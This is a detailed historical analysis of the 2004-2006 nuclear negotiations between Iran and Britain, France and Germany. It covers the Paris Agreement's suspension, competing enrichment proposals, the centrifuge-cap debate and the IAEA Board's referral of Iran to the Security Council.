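In January the Europeans said they took the phrase to mean that Iran must end its fuel-cycle work and dismantle the plants. Iran could keep its uranium mines, the mills that make yellowcake, waste stores, light-water power reactors (the ordinary kind, like Bushehr), and any other reactor that could not make much plutonium. Reuters' *Summary of the Latest Round of Nuclear Talks* (2005) reproduces the Europeans' confidential record of the meeting.

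The Iranians cited the NPT and the IAEA's Statute to argue that any solution had to respect their existing rights. They were willing to discuss more inspection and some restrictions on the level and extent of enrichment. The Europeans replied that Iran had missed the point, because the fuel cycle was the core of the problem, and they asked for a more detailed proposal.

The Paris text gives some support to both readings. It provides for suspension and never mentions cessation, as Iran's ambassador Ali Asghar Soltanieh later stressed in an interview with the Arms Control Association. The word "objective" also suggests something an outsider can measure, such as a cap on the number of centrifuges. But the guarantees were to cover Iran's "nuclear programme", and reactors running on imported fuel would still be a nuclear programme. The text is most likely no clearer because Iran would have refused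 to sign one that named cessation and the Europeans would have refused to sign one that accepted enrichment.

### What Iran offered

Iran gave its first written proposal to the political and security group on 17 January. According to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*, Iran offered to commit not to pursue weapons of mass destruction and to cooperate against terrorism and on Iraq and Afghanistan. It wanted both sides to reject any attack, threat of attack or sabotage against its nuclear sites, and it wanted the EU to lift restrictions on selling it conventional arms and goods with military uses. The proposal contained no limits on enrichment.

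By Iran's account, its negotiators proposed in February 2005 that the IAEA work out the technical and legal conditions under which Iran could enrich uranium. One of the three European governments agreed, but the other two did not. The proposal would have brought in the neutral third party that the Paris Agreement lacked. It would also have conceded Iran's main point, that it should be allowed to enrich, and left the agency to decide only the conditions.

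Iran presented its main offer to the steering committee on 23 March. *Some facts and Materials On the Peaceful nuclear Program* (2006), a dossier by the Islamic Republic of Iran built around texts by Javad Zarif, then its ambassador to the UN, lists the offer's contents in the most detail. Iran would enrich uranium only to the low level that reactors use, and only as much as its power reactors would need in a contingency. It would turn all of the product into fuel rods immediately, so that it held no stock of enriched gas that could be enriched further. It would not extract plutonium from used fuel. IAEA inspectors would be continuously present at the conversion and enrichment plants, which is more than the Additional Protocol requires. Iran's parliament would permanently ban nuclear weapons. Iran would restart work in phases, beginning with the least sensitive and moving to enrichment as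 confidence grew.

In return, Iran wanted guaranteed access to advanced nuclear technology, contracts with European companies to build nuclear power plants, and normal treatment under the export controls of the G8 group of industrial powers. It also wanted the EU to declare Iran a major source of energy.

A US State Department official and a European diplomat told the Arms Control Association that Iran had informally proposed a monitored plant with about 3,000 centrifuges. Zarif's list does not include a number of centrifuges.

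Zarif wrote that the package drew on ideas from independent scientists and observers in Europe and the United States. The Europeans did not dismiss it at once. Peter Jenkins, who sat in the British delegation, later recalled that "all of us were impressed", in an interview included in a report on Mousavian's memoirs on the American news site Common Dreams. The Europeans asked for a break, talked among themselves, and told the Iranians they needed more time. A week later one diplomat told Beatty (2005), of the newspaper *European Voice*, that the offer was "obviously well thought through". Another source said that the only real guarantee was for Iran to give up the fuel cycle completely.

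The offer had a practical gap because Iran could not yet make fuel rods. The enriched uranium would have had to be sent abroad or stored in Iran until a plant could process it. The published summaries of the March package do not mention sending it abroad.

On 29 April, at an informal meeting of the steering committee in London, Iran proposed a *General Framework for Objective Guarantees, Firm Guarantees and Firm Commitments*. In *Iran Offer at Informal Steering Committee Meeting*, Lewis (2005) highlighted its most controversial part, under which Iran would resume conversion at Isfahan and run some 3,000 centrifuges under IAEA surveillance. The Arms Control Association also lists a further six-month suspension of enrichment among the terms. The two descriptions are consistent if Isfahan was to restart first and the centrifuges later. According to Zarif, Iran offered to run Isfahan at low capacity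 with extra monitoring, and European officials rejected the offer without taking it to their ministers.

Mousavian was meanwhile testing his own plan with his European counterparts, before Iran's leaders had approved it. Isfahan would reopen but export everything it made to an agreed country, in exchange for yellowcake. Later, Natanz would run about 3,000 centrifuges and export all its enriched uranium too. Negotiations on a final settlement would continue for at most a year. Ingram (2005), in *EU3 negotiations with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, mentions a similar idea from May, under which Russia would enrich gas from Isfahan, return it to Iran as finished fuel and take back the used fuel. Exporting the product would have fixed the weakness in the March offer, since Iran would have kept neither gas to feed a hidden plant nor enriched uranium to enrich further.

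Rouhani sent the last proposal on 18 July, while the Europeans were drafting their own offer. Under it, Isfahan would start at low capacity, with agreed arrangements for importing its raw material and exporting the gas it produced. Natanz would begin on a limited scale, after more negotiation or on terms designed by the IAEA. It would reach full scale only under a further agreement, in step with the fuel needs of future reactors. Mohammad-Reza Saeidi, of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Iranian television that this was the minimum Iran could accept on the two plants (MEMRI, 2005).

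That fairly described the opening stage, but the last stage was still the full plant at Natanz. Although the Europeans would have had a veto over moving to that last stage, by accepting the first they would have agreed that Iran was on its way there.

### Three thousand centrifuges

Iran had a pilot plant of 164 centrifuges and planned to install more than 50,000. A cap of 3,000 was about 6 per cent of the planned number, so in Tehran it looked like a large concession. Rouhani told the *Financial Times* in April that Iran considered the Additional Protocol a sufficient guarantee by itself, so the proposals showed a willingness to compromise.

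Lewis quotes Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, who instead described the 3,000 machines as a single building block of the larger plant. Her institute estimated that this block could make enough highly enriched uranium for two to three bombs a year.

Both views were right, because reactors need far more enrichment than bombs do. A reactor the size of Bushehr uses more than 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium a year, whereas a bomb needs roughly 25 kilograms of high-enriched uranium. By a common rough estimate for this type of centrifuge, the full plant of 50,000 machines could have fuelled about one such reactor, so 3,000 machines would have made about three weeks' worth of fuel a year. Persbo (2005), in *Raising the stakes*, found the same mismatch at Isfahan, where the plant could make 200 tonnes of UF6 a year but the 6,000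 megawatts of reactors Iran had announced would need about 1,800. He judged the early stages of Iran's fuel cycle too small for its power programme but "very suitable" for weapons.

This made a cap on the plant's size awkward for everyone. A smaller plant would reassure Europe more but make less sense as a source of fuel, and only a very small one would be too small to matter for weapons. The institute estimated that the 164-machine pilot cascade would have needed six to nine years to make enough material for one bomb. A limit near that size would have eased concern about how much material Iran could make, but according to Mousavian, Iran's leaders insisted on at least 3,000 machines.

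What Iran did with the enriched uranium mattered at least as much as the number of machines. At two to three bombs a year, 3,000 machines would need four to six months to enrich enough natural uranium for each bomb. A country that already holds enough reactor-grade uranium has done about three quarters of the work, so the same machines could do the rest in four to six weeks. Inspectors living at the plant would probably notice within days, but governments would then have very little time to agree on a response. If Iran had kept its promise to make the uranium into fuel rods at once, or had exported it, each bomb would still have taken four to six months. The uranium in fresh fuel rods can be recovered and turned back into gas, but that takes time and would be hard to hide from resident inspectors.

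### The case for cessation

American officials worried more about what the declared plant's operators would learn than about what it would produce. The State Department official told the Arms Control Association that Iranian staff could use the experience in a secret plant. American officials believed Iran had not yet mastered key steps, including making the gas and running centrifuges for long periods. Jenkins remembered that Britain would not allow Iran even 20 centrifuges for research, "because we ourselves had mastered the technology with even fewer than that".

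If this argument is right, any cap above zero is too high, and no inspection arrangement at Natanz would solve the problem. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they cannot stop engineers from gaining skill. The argument was stronger in 2005 than it would be later, because Iran was still at an early stage.

A complete ban would also have been simpler to police. If Iran had been allowed no centrifuges, any rotor or order for parts that came to light would have been evidence of a violation. With a licensed plant of 3,000 machines, Iran could have said the same rotor was a spare. Inspectors had already faced this kind of problem in 2004 with parts that were outside the suspension.

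Iran also had a legal way out of any agreement. The NPT allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its security at risk, and North Korea had already invoked that clause. Persbo mentions observers who feared that Iran would build up its capacity as a member in good standing and then withdraw.

The Europeans also doubted that the plant had a civilian purpose. In an August memorandum circulated by the IAEA (2005), they described Iran's March proposals as a plan for the early production of fissile material "without a comprehensible explanation of the civilian use". Russia had committed to supply fuel for the lifetime of the reactors it built in Iran. According to the European record of the January talks, Iran had made no economic calculations for its fuel cycle and "recognises explicitly" that it cannot justify the programme on economic grounds. The record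 was not neutral, since in it the Europeans also called Iran's quotations from the treaty "selective and biased". Zarif later wrote that producing fuel at home made "perfect economic sense", though he added that cost should not be the only test.

Iran's better argument was that foreign suppliers had let it down before. The IAEA's *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005) lists its grievances. In 1975 Iran bought 10 per cent of a French enrichment plant and provided a billion dollars in finance, but by its own account it never received any uranium. The United States took two million dollars for research reactor fuel and delivered neither the fuel nor a refund. A government with that history had reason to want its own supply, but 3,000 centrifuges would not have freed Iran from its suppliers. As a fuel project, they made sense only as the first stage of a much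 larger enrichment programme, which the Europeans were trying to prevent.

The case for cessation was weakest on secret plants, which seemed to worry its supporters most. If Natanz had closed, Iran would still have had the drawings it had bought and the skills of the people who had assembled more than a thousand rotors. Under the March offer, inspectors would have worked on site and met the programme's staff. It is hard to say which arrangement would have made a hidden plant less likely, because cessation would have kept Iran's engineers less experienced, while a limited plant might have kept foreigners better informed about them.

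In the long-running dispute over Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Persbo thought that Iran still had a right to nuclear energy despite its safeguards failures. He was critical of Iran's record, and called it "most unfortunate" that the treaty did not suspend the right of a state that had extensively broken its safeguards agreement.

### What Washington added in March

Ingram recalls that, before the American election of 2004, Secretary of State Colin Powell called the administration "agnostic" about the talks. His successor, Condoleezza Rice, changed that position on 11 March 2005 by announcing that the United States would drop its objection to Iran's WTO application and consider licences for civilian aircraft parts case by case. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, said that the Europeans had asked for these incentives. The Europeans needed them because they had promised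 in Paris to support WTO talks that the United States had repeatedly blocked, and because European firms needed American licences to sell some of the parts.

The concessions were small. Iran would be allowed to start a long negotiation with the WTO and might be able to buy some spare parts. Mousavian dismissed them two days later as insignificant. Persbo reports that Iran wanted a security guarantee from the United States, which Europe could not provide. American troops were by then in two neighbouring countries, and Rice's announcement did not address that.

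In exchange, the three European foreign ministers committed themselves in their letter of 10 March to push for referral to the Security Council if Iran stopped negotiating or cooperating with the inspectors. The Arms Control Association regarded this as a more explicit statement of existing policy. Ingram thought the Europeans had conceded more than that, because they had also agreed to oppose outright any resumption of enrichment and now had less room for manoeuvre.

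For a short time, it was unclear whether Washington might accept a deal that left Iran with some enrichment. Adam Ereli, the State Department's spokesman, would not answer the question on 18 March. The American aim was clear by 19 May, when Nicholas Burns, the department's third-ranking official, told a Senate committee that Iran should negotiate "the eventual cessation and dismantling" of all its sensitive fuel-cycle work. The United States had moved closer to the talks but still did not accept what Iran was proposing in them.

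### Whether Europe misread Iran

Mousavian writes that François Nicoullaud, the French ambassador in Tehran, told him on 12 April that enrichment in Iran was an American red line "which the EU cannot cross". When Mousavian took his own plan round Europe, his German counterpart, Michael Schaefer, encouraged him. Stanislas de Laboulaye, the political director of the French foreign ministry, said it depended on the British. John Sawers, his British equivalent, said Washington would not accept a single working centrifuge on Iranian soil.

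The report on Common Dreams concludes that France and Germany were ready to negotiate and that Britain vetoed the deal at American insistence. Jenkins's recollections support part of this. He knew his government would accept no proposal that included enrichment, however good its safeguards, and felt "in my heart of hearts" that discussing one was a waste of time. But he also described eliminating Iran's enrichment capability as the British objective and gave a British technical reason for refusing even 20 centrifuges, so Britain does not seem to have needed much American persuasion.

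US Embassy Paris' *Iran* (2005), a secret cable of 12 May, also casts doubt on the claim about France. It reports that on 11 May Laboulaye told an American diplomat that "we have proof" that Iranian enrichment had nothing to do with civilian programmes. He may have been telling each visitor what they wanted to hear, but his remark makes it hard to believe that only Britain was keeping France from a deal.

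More importantly, Jenkins admitted that when the Iranians said clearly that they would not give up the right to enrich, the Europeans hoped this was an opening position. He did not think the Europeans had "realised fully in March 2005" that Iran would refuse to give up enrichment. They expected that enough incentives, together with the threat of the Security Council, would make it give in. Nicoullaud and five other former European ambassadors to Iran later recalled in a joint statement that Iran had been ready to discuss a ceiling on centrifuges, while the Europeans and Americans wanted it to abandon enrichment entirely.

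This judgement was wrong, but there was evidence for it at the time. That spring, the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Negotiators' Veiled Flexibility* noted that Iranian officials sounded more accommodating when they spoke to audiences at home. Sirous Nasseri, who led the delegation, said on Iranian television that giving up the talks would do the country "long-term fundamental damage". Rouhani told students that Iran's economic relations depended on settling the nuclear question, and that Iran could not count on Russia or China to veto measures against it. In remarks translated by MEMRI, Mousavian said the talks had made possible long-term gas contracts with India, China and others. Iran had also retreated under pressure before, widening its suspension in February and November 2004, and in March 2005 it offered new limits on the size of its programme.

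Because Iran kept making concessions, the Europeans assumed that it would eventually give up enrichment entirely. But the concessions had all concerned the size, timing and supervision of enrichment. Iran had never withdrawn its claim that it would eventually enrich, which its officials had repeated since the week of the Tehran statement.

The refusal is easier to defend than the misreading. The Europeans would have given up a complete halt, verified by inspectors, and accepted a plant with real weapons potential in a country where the IAEA could not yet rule out hidden work. They also could not be sure who had the power to commit Iran. Mousavian proposed his plan without authority and learned only afterwards, from Rouhani, that the leadership accepted it. By Mousavian's account, Khamenei had already reacted to the news from Nicoullaud by telling Rouhani to restart Isfahan. Mousavian has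 an interest in showing that his team came close to a settlement.

The Europeans' failure to test the offer is harder to defend. They could have asked for fewer machines, export of all the uranium, or a delay of several years before any enrichment, to find out whether Iran's stated minimum was its real one. Persbo, who blamed both sides for entering the talks with inflexible preconditions, points out that the International Court of Justice has treated willingness to consider the other side's proposals as evidence of good faith. Zarif complained that Europe took nearly five months to answer the March package while the suspension was still in force.

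### Geneva, 25 May

By early May senior Iranian officials were saying publicly that some of the suspended work might soon restart. The three foreign ministers and Javier Solana, the EU's High Representative, sent Rouhani a warning, which the French delivered in Tehran on 11 May and shared with the Americans. They wrote that any change to the suspension would be "a clear breach of the Paris Agreement" and would end the negotiations. They added that the talks would inevitably take time, given the two sides' starting positions. ElBaradei broadly approved of the letter but thought it should have offered some incentives.

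Laboulaye was less confident in private than the letter suggested. He told the US Embassy in Paris that conversion was a "gray area", because the IAEA's 2003 definition had left it out and some governments might not regard it as enrichment. He thought Iran might restart Isfahan as early as 14 May. The Europeans planned to call an emergency meeting of the Board and tell Iran to return to the Paris terms "or else", but he admitted the "or else" would be hard to draft. He wanted to gain time and win over Russia, whose position he considered central to China's.

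Rouhani met the ministers and Solana in Geneva on 25 May, the first meeting at that level for six months. Jack Straw said afterwards, in a statement printed by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, that Europe would make detailed proposals by the end of July or the beginning of August and that the Paris Agreement would remain in force. Iran would therefore keep everything suspended for about two more months.

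Iran was to elect a new president in June, and Mousavian writes that the leadership had approved his plan only on condition that the Europeans accepted it before the vote. The Geneva timetable put Europe's answer after the election, by which time the approval would have lapsed. Straw did not mention this consequence, and the ministers may not have known of the condition. Few people expected much progress before the election anyway, and an agreement with an outgoing government would also have been risky.

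The two sides also left Geneva with different ideas of what Europe had promised. According to Iran, Rouhani's delegation made clear that any proposal had to provide for a gradual resumption of enrichment, and that it would reject cessation or a long suspension as contrary to the Paris Agreement. Straw's account of what the Europeans had promised did not mention enrichment. In June Iran's delegate told the IAEA Board that producing nuclear fuel was central to any agreement, and that Iran could not keep its plants idle for much longer.

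## How the suspension ended, August 2005 to February 2006

Europe had promised Iran detailed proposals by the end of July or early August 2005, and Iran decided to restart the conversion plant at Isfahan before it had seen them. On 27 July Khatami, in his last days as president, told reporters he hoped the proposals would allow Isfahan to reopen. "But whether they do or not, we're going to resume the activities," he added, according to AFP's *Iran To Resume Nuclear Conversion, Khatami Tells EU* (2005).

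According to DW's *Iran Readies to Resume Nuclear Work*, an Iranian official said on state television on 1 August that Javier Solana had missed a midday deadline and that Iran would send a letter to the IAEA within half an hour. Iran had set the deadline itself, and the European Union denied having agreed to one. Iran acknowledged in the letter that the Europeans had until early August.

In the letter, which the IAEA circulated to its members, Iran cited a 29 July message from the three foreign ministers as the main sign that the coming offer would be "totally unacceptable". The message may have confirmed Iran's decision, but it cannot have caused it, because Khatami had announced the restart two days earlier. Iran also wrote that no incentive would make it compromise on its right to nuclear technology, and that such offers were "demeaning".

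Iran presented the restart at Isfahan as a small step. It said it would keep negotiating and leave its centrifuges idle, and it called the work there "virtually proliferation free". But it had expressly agreed in Paris to stop that work.

Iran had meant to start that same day. The IAEA replied that it first had to install cameras and check the uranium, which would take until the following week, and that Iran should leave the seals and the material alone until then. Rouhani agreed to wait, though he wrote to ElBaradei twice to hurry him, according to CBS News' *Iran Nuke Plans On Hold, Again*. Iran had good reason to wait. It could legally end the suspension, but the Safeguards Agreement was binding, and running the plant without monitoring might have given the Board a new breach to report. Rouhani was less patient with the Europeans. He said Iran had to keep the freeze only while the talks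 made progress, and that if they were wasting time the Paris Agreement was "not an obstacle".

### What Europe offered and what it asked

The three governments and Solana delivered their offer on 5 August. It was about 30 pages long, and the full text is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives* (2005).

The Europeans asked Iran for "a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities" apart from building and running light-water power and research reactors. Ministers would review the agreement every ten years, but any change would need the consent of both sides, so the Europeans could have kept the ban in place for as long as they liked. They avoided the word "cessation", but that is what they were asking for. Taken literally, their wording also ruled out uranium mining and milling, which they had said in January that Iran could keep.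 This may have been loose drafting, though it would be odd to be careless on this point.

They also demanded that Iran ratify the Additional Protocol by the end of 2005 and promise never to leave the NPT. Iran would let inspectors visit any site and interview any person they thought relevant, which went beyond the Protocol. It would send all used fuel back to the supplier and stop building the reactor at Arak. A joint group would look for other uses for the closed plants and other jobs for their staff.

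Europe's most substantial offer in return was help securing nuclear fuel. If Russia or another supplier failed to deliver, European and Iranian officials would meet at once to find another, and the Europeans would help set up a store outside Iran with enough fuel for five years. This partly answered Iran's complaint about unreliable suppliers. But the emergency mechanism would not apply if the supplier had stopped because of "proliferation or safeguards related concerns". A government that wanted to cut Iran off for political reasons would very likely cite such concerns.

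The rest of the offer was less substantial. Britain and France would reaffirm a 1995 pledge not to use nuclear weapons, with some exceptions, against NPT members that had none. That pledge already covered Iran. Europe would declare Iran a long-term source of oil and gas, as Iran had asked in March, and work for an early trade agreement. It would promote sales of aircraft parts and discuss sales of whole aircraft. The Europeans promised "not to impede" Iran's participation in open tenders for civil nuclear projects. They also offered help with earthquake mapping, natural herbicides and tourism.

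Iran rejected the offer on Saturday 6 August, according to China Daily (2005). In its written response, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *E3 Proposal to Iran, August 5, 2005* (2005), Iran called the offer an insult to the nation and demanded an apology. It complained that the Europeans had not even mentioned "objective guarantees", "firm guarantees" or "firm commitments", the key phrases of the Paris Agreement. The offer's preamble did mention "objective guarantees", but Iran was right that the other two phrases were missing. Its objection to the phrase "not to impede" was also fair, because the NPT commits its members to facilitate exchanges of peaceful nuclear technology, which requires more than not impeding them.

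The Europeans said the text was open to discussion. They proposed a meeting in Paris on 31 August, and wrote in their covering letter that they expected Iran to have further ideas. In *Douste-Blazy Statement on EU-3 Proposal to Iran*, the French foreign minister, Douste-Blazy (2005), made discussion conditional on Iran not calling the suspension into question. An EU diplomat quoted in PBS News Hour's *EU Demands End to Iranian Fuel Enrichment* (2005) was blunter, saying that Iran had two choices and that the wrong one could only mean it wanted nuclear weapons. Iran could probably have bargained over the store of fuel or the aircraft, but nobody in Europe had suggested that it could bargain over enrichment.

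### The restart and the Paris text

On Monday 8 August, workers at Isfahan fed yellowcake into the first part of the process line while inspectors were still installing the extra cameras. The inspectors finished by 10 August, and that day Iran removed the IAEA's seals from the rest of the line and from the UF4 it had built up over the winter. The plant then ran under surveillance, and its UF6 stayed under the agency's cameras and seals, according to the inspection reports in Annan's letter to the Security Council.

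Whether Iran had broken its word depends on how one interprets its promise to sustain the suspension "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term agreement. Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, gave the official interpretation in a January 2006 interview with Meier (*Interview with Ambassador Ali Asghar Soltanieh*). He said that Europe had violated the Paris Agreement by proposing to exclude enrichment, that this had stopped the negotiations, and that Iran could therefore end the suspension.

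The dates do not support him. Iran had given notice four days before it received the offer, as Langenbach pointed out in a brief for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group. On 1 August the Europeans were still within the time Iran had accepted in Geneva and were proposing another meeting. Rouhani's argument that the talks were continuing but making no progress was more honest, and the vague wording of the Paris text made it harder to refute.

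Iran broke no law by resuming conversion, even if it did break its word. *Iran's Resumption of Its Nuclear Program* (Kirgis 2005), written for the American Society of International Law, explained that the NPT allows members without nuclear weapons to have nuclear plants for peaceful purposes under inspection. The Paris Agreement had added no legal duty to stop. In May the three ministers had warned Rouhani of a "clear breach" of that agreement. In August their governments asked for a Board meeting in a memorandum circulated by the IAEA, but they said only that resuming conversion would be "inconsistent with the maintenance of the suspension requested by the Board". The Board could not enforce a political bargain between four governments, and the suspension it had requested was voluntary.

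### The Board turns to the older failures

The Board made three decisions over the next six months. It never found that restarting Isfahan or Natanz was itself a violation.

| Date | Vote | On the suspension | On Iran's reporting failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2005 | Adopted by consensus | Urges Iran to restore it voluntarily | No finding |
| 24 September 2005 | 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions | Urges Iran again to restore it | Finds non-compliance but postpones the report to the Security Council |
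| 4 February 2006 | 27 to 3 | Calls it necessary and names research | Has the case reported to the Security Council |

In August all the IAEA's governors agreed on the wording of a resolution that set no ultimatum (RFE/RL, 2005). They expressed "serious concern" and urged Iran to resume the suspension and let inspectors put the seals back. ElBaradei said the suspension was voluntary but still mattered because of Iran's past secrecy (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statements on Iran*, 2005). Mohammad Saeedi, the deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, correctly replied that "we are not obligated to implement it" (PBS News Hour, 2005).

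The Europeans needed another ground if they wanted to go further. ASIL's *Iran's Resumption of its Nuclear Program*, an addendum to Kirgis's article, discussed Article 19 of the Safeguards Agreement, which applies when inspectors cannot rule out diversion. Article 19 would have been awkward to use because ElBaradei had accounted for all the uranium Iran had declared. The Board would have had to rely on the possibility of undeclared uranium, which nobody had found.

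The governors instead based their September resolution on the record of 2003. They found that Iran's "many failures and breaches", as detailed in ElBaradei's report of 10 November 2003, constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute. Every failure in that report was at least 22 months old, and the governors acknowledged that Iran had made good progress in correcting them. In November 2003, they had deplored Iran's conduct on almost the same facts but had not found Iran in non-compliance. The restart appears only in the resolution's preamble, where the governors deplored Iran's refusal to suspend work again.

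The governors also made a second finding, which did not require a breach. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the agency notifies the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence. The governors found that Iran's history of concealment, the nature of its activities and the resulting lack of confidence had raised such questions. This finding was closer to what worried them, because Iran had just ended part of the suspension, which was meant to build confidence.

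The Board left open when it would report Iran to the Security Council, even though the Statute says that it "shall report" non-compliance. The vote helps to explain why. The Board had usually adopted its resolutions on Iran by consensus, but this time Venezuela voted against and 12 members abstained (Al Bawaba, *U.N. nuclear watchdog OKs Iran resolution*, 2005). The abstainers included China and Russia, which could both veto Security Council resolutions. Straw (2005), in *U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw Welcomes IAEA Board Resolution*, called the size of the majority very important, while the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) treated the split as evidence that there was no international consensus against Iran.

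### Natanz and the referral

Iran kept Isfahan running through the autumn and began a second batch of 150 drums of yellowcake on 16 November. It also cooperated more with inspectors. It let them enter buildings they had asked to see at Parchin, a military site, and interview two people who had dealt with its foreign suppliers. In November the Board again put off the report, to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006).

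By then Ali Larijani, a critic of the Paris deal, had taken over Rouhani's post. Soltanieh told Meier that Larijani had announced before 5 December that Iran could no longer suspend research. Soltanieh also said that Iranian officials repeated this to the Europeans when talks resumed in Vienna on 21 December. On 3 January 2006 Iran told the IAEA it would restart research and development on 9 January. It removed the seals at Natanz and two related sites on 10 and 11 January, with inspectors watching.

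Iran did not start enriching at once. By 30 January inspectors had seen no new centrifuges and no gas going into the old ones, though staff were rebuilding the gas-handling system at the pilot plant and testing rotors. As in 2004, the agency had difficulty supervising the work. With the seals off centrifuge parts and raw materials, it said it could do so effectively only at the pilot plant. Soltanieh said his government's scientists had been "sitting doing nothing" and called the decision to resume research "irreversible", but he stressed that work at the commercial plant was still suspended.

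The Board voted on 4 February to report the case to the Security Council. RFE/RL's *IAEA Final Resolution* records that the Board now deemed it necessary for Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work, "including research and development". This wording closed the gap in the Paris text that Iran had been using since November 2004. The Board asked ElBaradei to tell the Council that these steps were required of Iran "by the Board" (IAEA, 2006), though it still had no power to compel them. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that Iran then ended short-notice inspections and said it would resume enrichment work. On 31 July 2006 the Security Council made suspension mandatory in Resolution 1696.

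Iranian officials and their critics later disagreed about why the Board had referred Iran. Soltanieh argued in 2007 that the Board had acted only because Iran resumed research it had voluntarily suspended. Goldschmidt and Perkovich answered that the breaches came before the restart and had nothing to do with it. They wrote that the Board could have reported Iran in 2003, and finally did so because Iran was not cooperating enough to settle the remaining questions.

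They were right about the legal ground, but Soltanieh explained the timing better. Iran's cooperation was no worse in January than it had been in September, when the Board held back, and ElBaradei had reported some improvement in November. The difference was that the first seals had come off at Natanz, 25 days before the vote. New evidence may also have won over some members. On 31 January the agency's Olli Heinonen briefed them on alleged studies of uranium conversion, high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle, which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* described as specific evidence of a possible weapons dimension. Iran called the allegations baseless.

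### Four explanations

Europe's refusal to accept any enrichment is the explanation for the breakdown that best fits the dates. Jenkins calls it the "essential cause". He writes that Europe's rejection of Iran's March proposal for a limited, closely monitored programme convinced Khamenei that the Europeans wanted an indefinite suspension, which he had never intended to concede. Mousavian's account of Khamenei's April instruction to restart Isfahan supports this explanation. Both men wrote years later and thought Europe should have accepted a deal, but Iran's public warnings in May 2005 are consistent with their accounts.

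Iran restarted conversion at Isfahan first and left its centrifuges at Natanz idle for another five months. Khatami mentioned Isfahan when he said what he hoped the European offer would include. Europe might therefore have kept the suspension at Natanz going for a while by allowing only conversion at Isfahan, perhaps with the gas sent abroad. This would not have been a lasting solution, since Iran's July proposal already envisaged a limited start at Natanz after further talks. But the Europeans made no such offer, which would have separated conversion from the more dangerous activity of enrichment.

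A less charitable explanation is that Iran had always planned to end the suspension once its conversion plant at Isfahan was ready. Rouhani's boast about finishing the plant during the talks gives this some support. So does Iran's lack of any immediate use for the gas it produced, since it had no industrial enrichment plant. Two Western diplomats told the Arms Control Association that Iran probably restarted conversion partly to overcome the Isfahan plant's technical limitations.

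The dates contradict the simple version of this theory, that Iran was only waiting for the plant to work. Iran agreed to shut Isfahan in November 2004, when the plant was already making UF6 by the tonne. In that case it would have kept conversion out of the Paris Agreement, as it had kept it out of the earlier arrangements. Instead it made no more UF6 for over eight months. The plant was not really ready even when Iran restarted it, since a source close to the IAEA told Arms Control Today that Iran was still having trouble making gas suitable for enrichment. It is more plausible, as the diplomats suggested, that Iranian engineers needed to run the plant to fix it, which gave Iran a reason to resent each month of delay and to restart Isfahan first. That does not show that Iran had negotiated in bad faith from the start.

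The lack of American commitments explains why Europe's offer was weak better than it explains Iran's decision. Iran wanted a security assurance from the United States, but only Britain and France gave one. Yet American policy toward Iran did not get worse that summer. Washington had become more supportive of the talks in March, and Iran's application to open negotiations with the World Trade Organization had succeeded, which the Europeans could list as a benefit already delivered.

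Iran did not ask for American guarantees when it explained the restart. In its letter of 1 August it blamed "extraneous pressures", presumably from Washington, for Europe's failure to consider the March proposal. When Meier asked Soltanieh what the United States could contribute to a final agreement, he answered that it should "not put obstacles in the way" and let the Europeans do their work. He may have been too proud to ask for more. But on this evidence American opposition to enrichment mattered more to Iran than the absence of American promises, and Iran would probably also have rejected a bigger package from Washington that still excluded enrichment.

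The election of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad is the easiest explanation to test, at least for Isfahan, because the plant there was due to restart before he took office. He won in June, and many observers expected him to take a harder line, but it was Khatami, the outgoing president, who announced the restart on 27 July. Rouhani's team sent formal notice on 1 August. Khamenei endorsed Ahmadinejad on 3 August, and Ahmadinejad was due to take his oath on the 6th. The restart slipped to 8 August only because the inspectors needed time to install their cameras.

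Ahmadinejad's victory could still have influenced the outgoing government, which had known the result for a month. Rouhani's team may not have wanted to leave its successors the credit for reopening Isfahan, and the leadership's approval of Mousavian's compromise had been valid only until the election. This is speculation, though, and Khamenei, who made the final decisions, was in office both before and after the election. The new government played a larger part in what happened in January 2006. Its chief negotiator, Larijani, declared research outside the negotiations, and Iran removed the seals at Natanz five months into Ahmadinejad's presidency. Rouhani had also wanted to start work at Natanz, but in July he had proposed doing so by agreement.

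## What the pause changed in Iran's enrichment programme

Iran fed uranium gas into a centrifuge again in February 2006, about 27 months after it had shut down its cascade at Natanz. It stopped making centrifuge parts for only about 16 months, in two separate periods, and stopped converting uranium at Isfahan for less than nine months.

| Activity | Stopped | Restarted | Stopped again | Restarted again | Total |
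|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges at Natanz | 12 November 2003 | February 2006 | No | – | About 27 months |
| Making centrifuge parts | 9 April 2004 | 29 June 2004 | 22 November 2004 | 10 January 2006 | About 16 months |
| Conversion at Isfahan | 22 November 2004 | 8 August 2005 | No | – | About 8½ months |

The actual halts did not match these dates exactly. The first halt in manufacturing was only partial, because three private workshops kept making centrifuge parts through the spring of 2004 (IAEA, 2004). The January 2006 restart date is the day Iran began removing the seals, and inspectors had seen no new centrifuges assembled by the end of that month. At Isfahan, staff kept turning intermediate compounds into UF4 until 18 February 2005. If that counts as conversion, the plant stopped for less than six months.

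All three activities were paused together only from 22 November 2004 to 8 August 2005, less than a third of the 27 months. In August 2005, the EU counted these eight months, while Iran claimed nearly 20.

### The programme at five dates

| Date | Centrifuges | Conversion | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | One 164-machine cascade almost installed; probably about 1,000 assembled rotors | Isfahan plant unfinished | Small tests with gas |
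| October 2004 | Cascade idle; 1,274 assembled rotors | 22.5 of 37 tonnes of yellowcake fed in; 40 to 45 kg of UF6 made by June | None |
| August 2005 | Cascade idle; rotors under seal | Plant running again; 6.8 tonnes of uranium turned into UF6 by the 29th | None |
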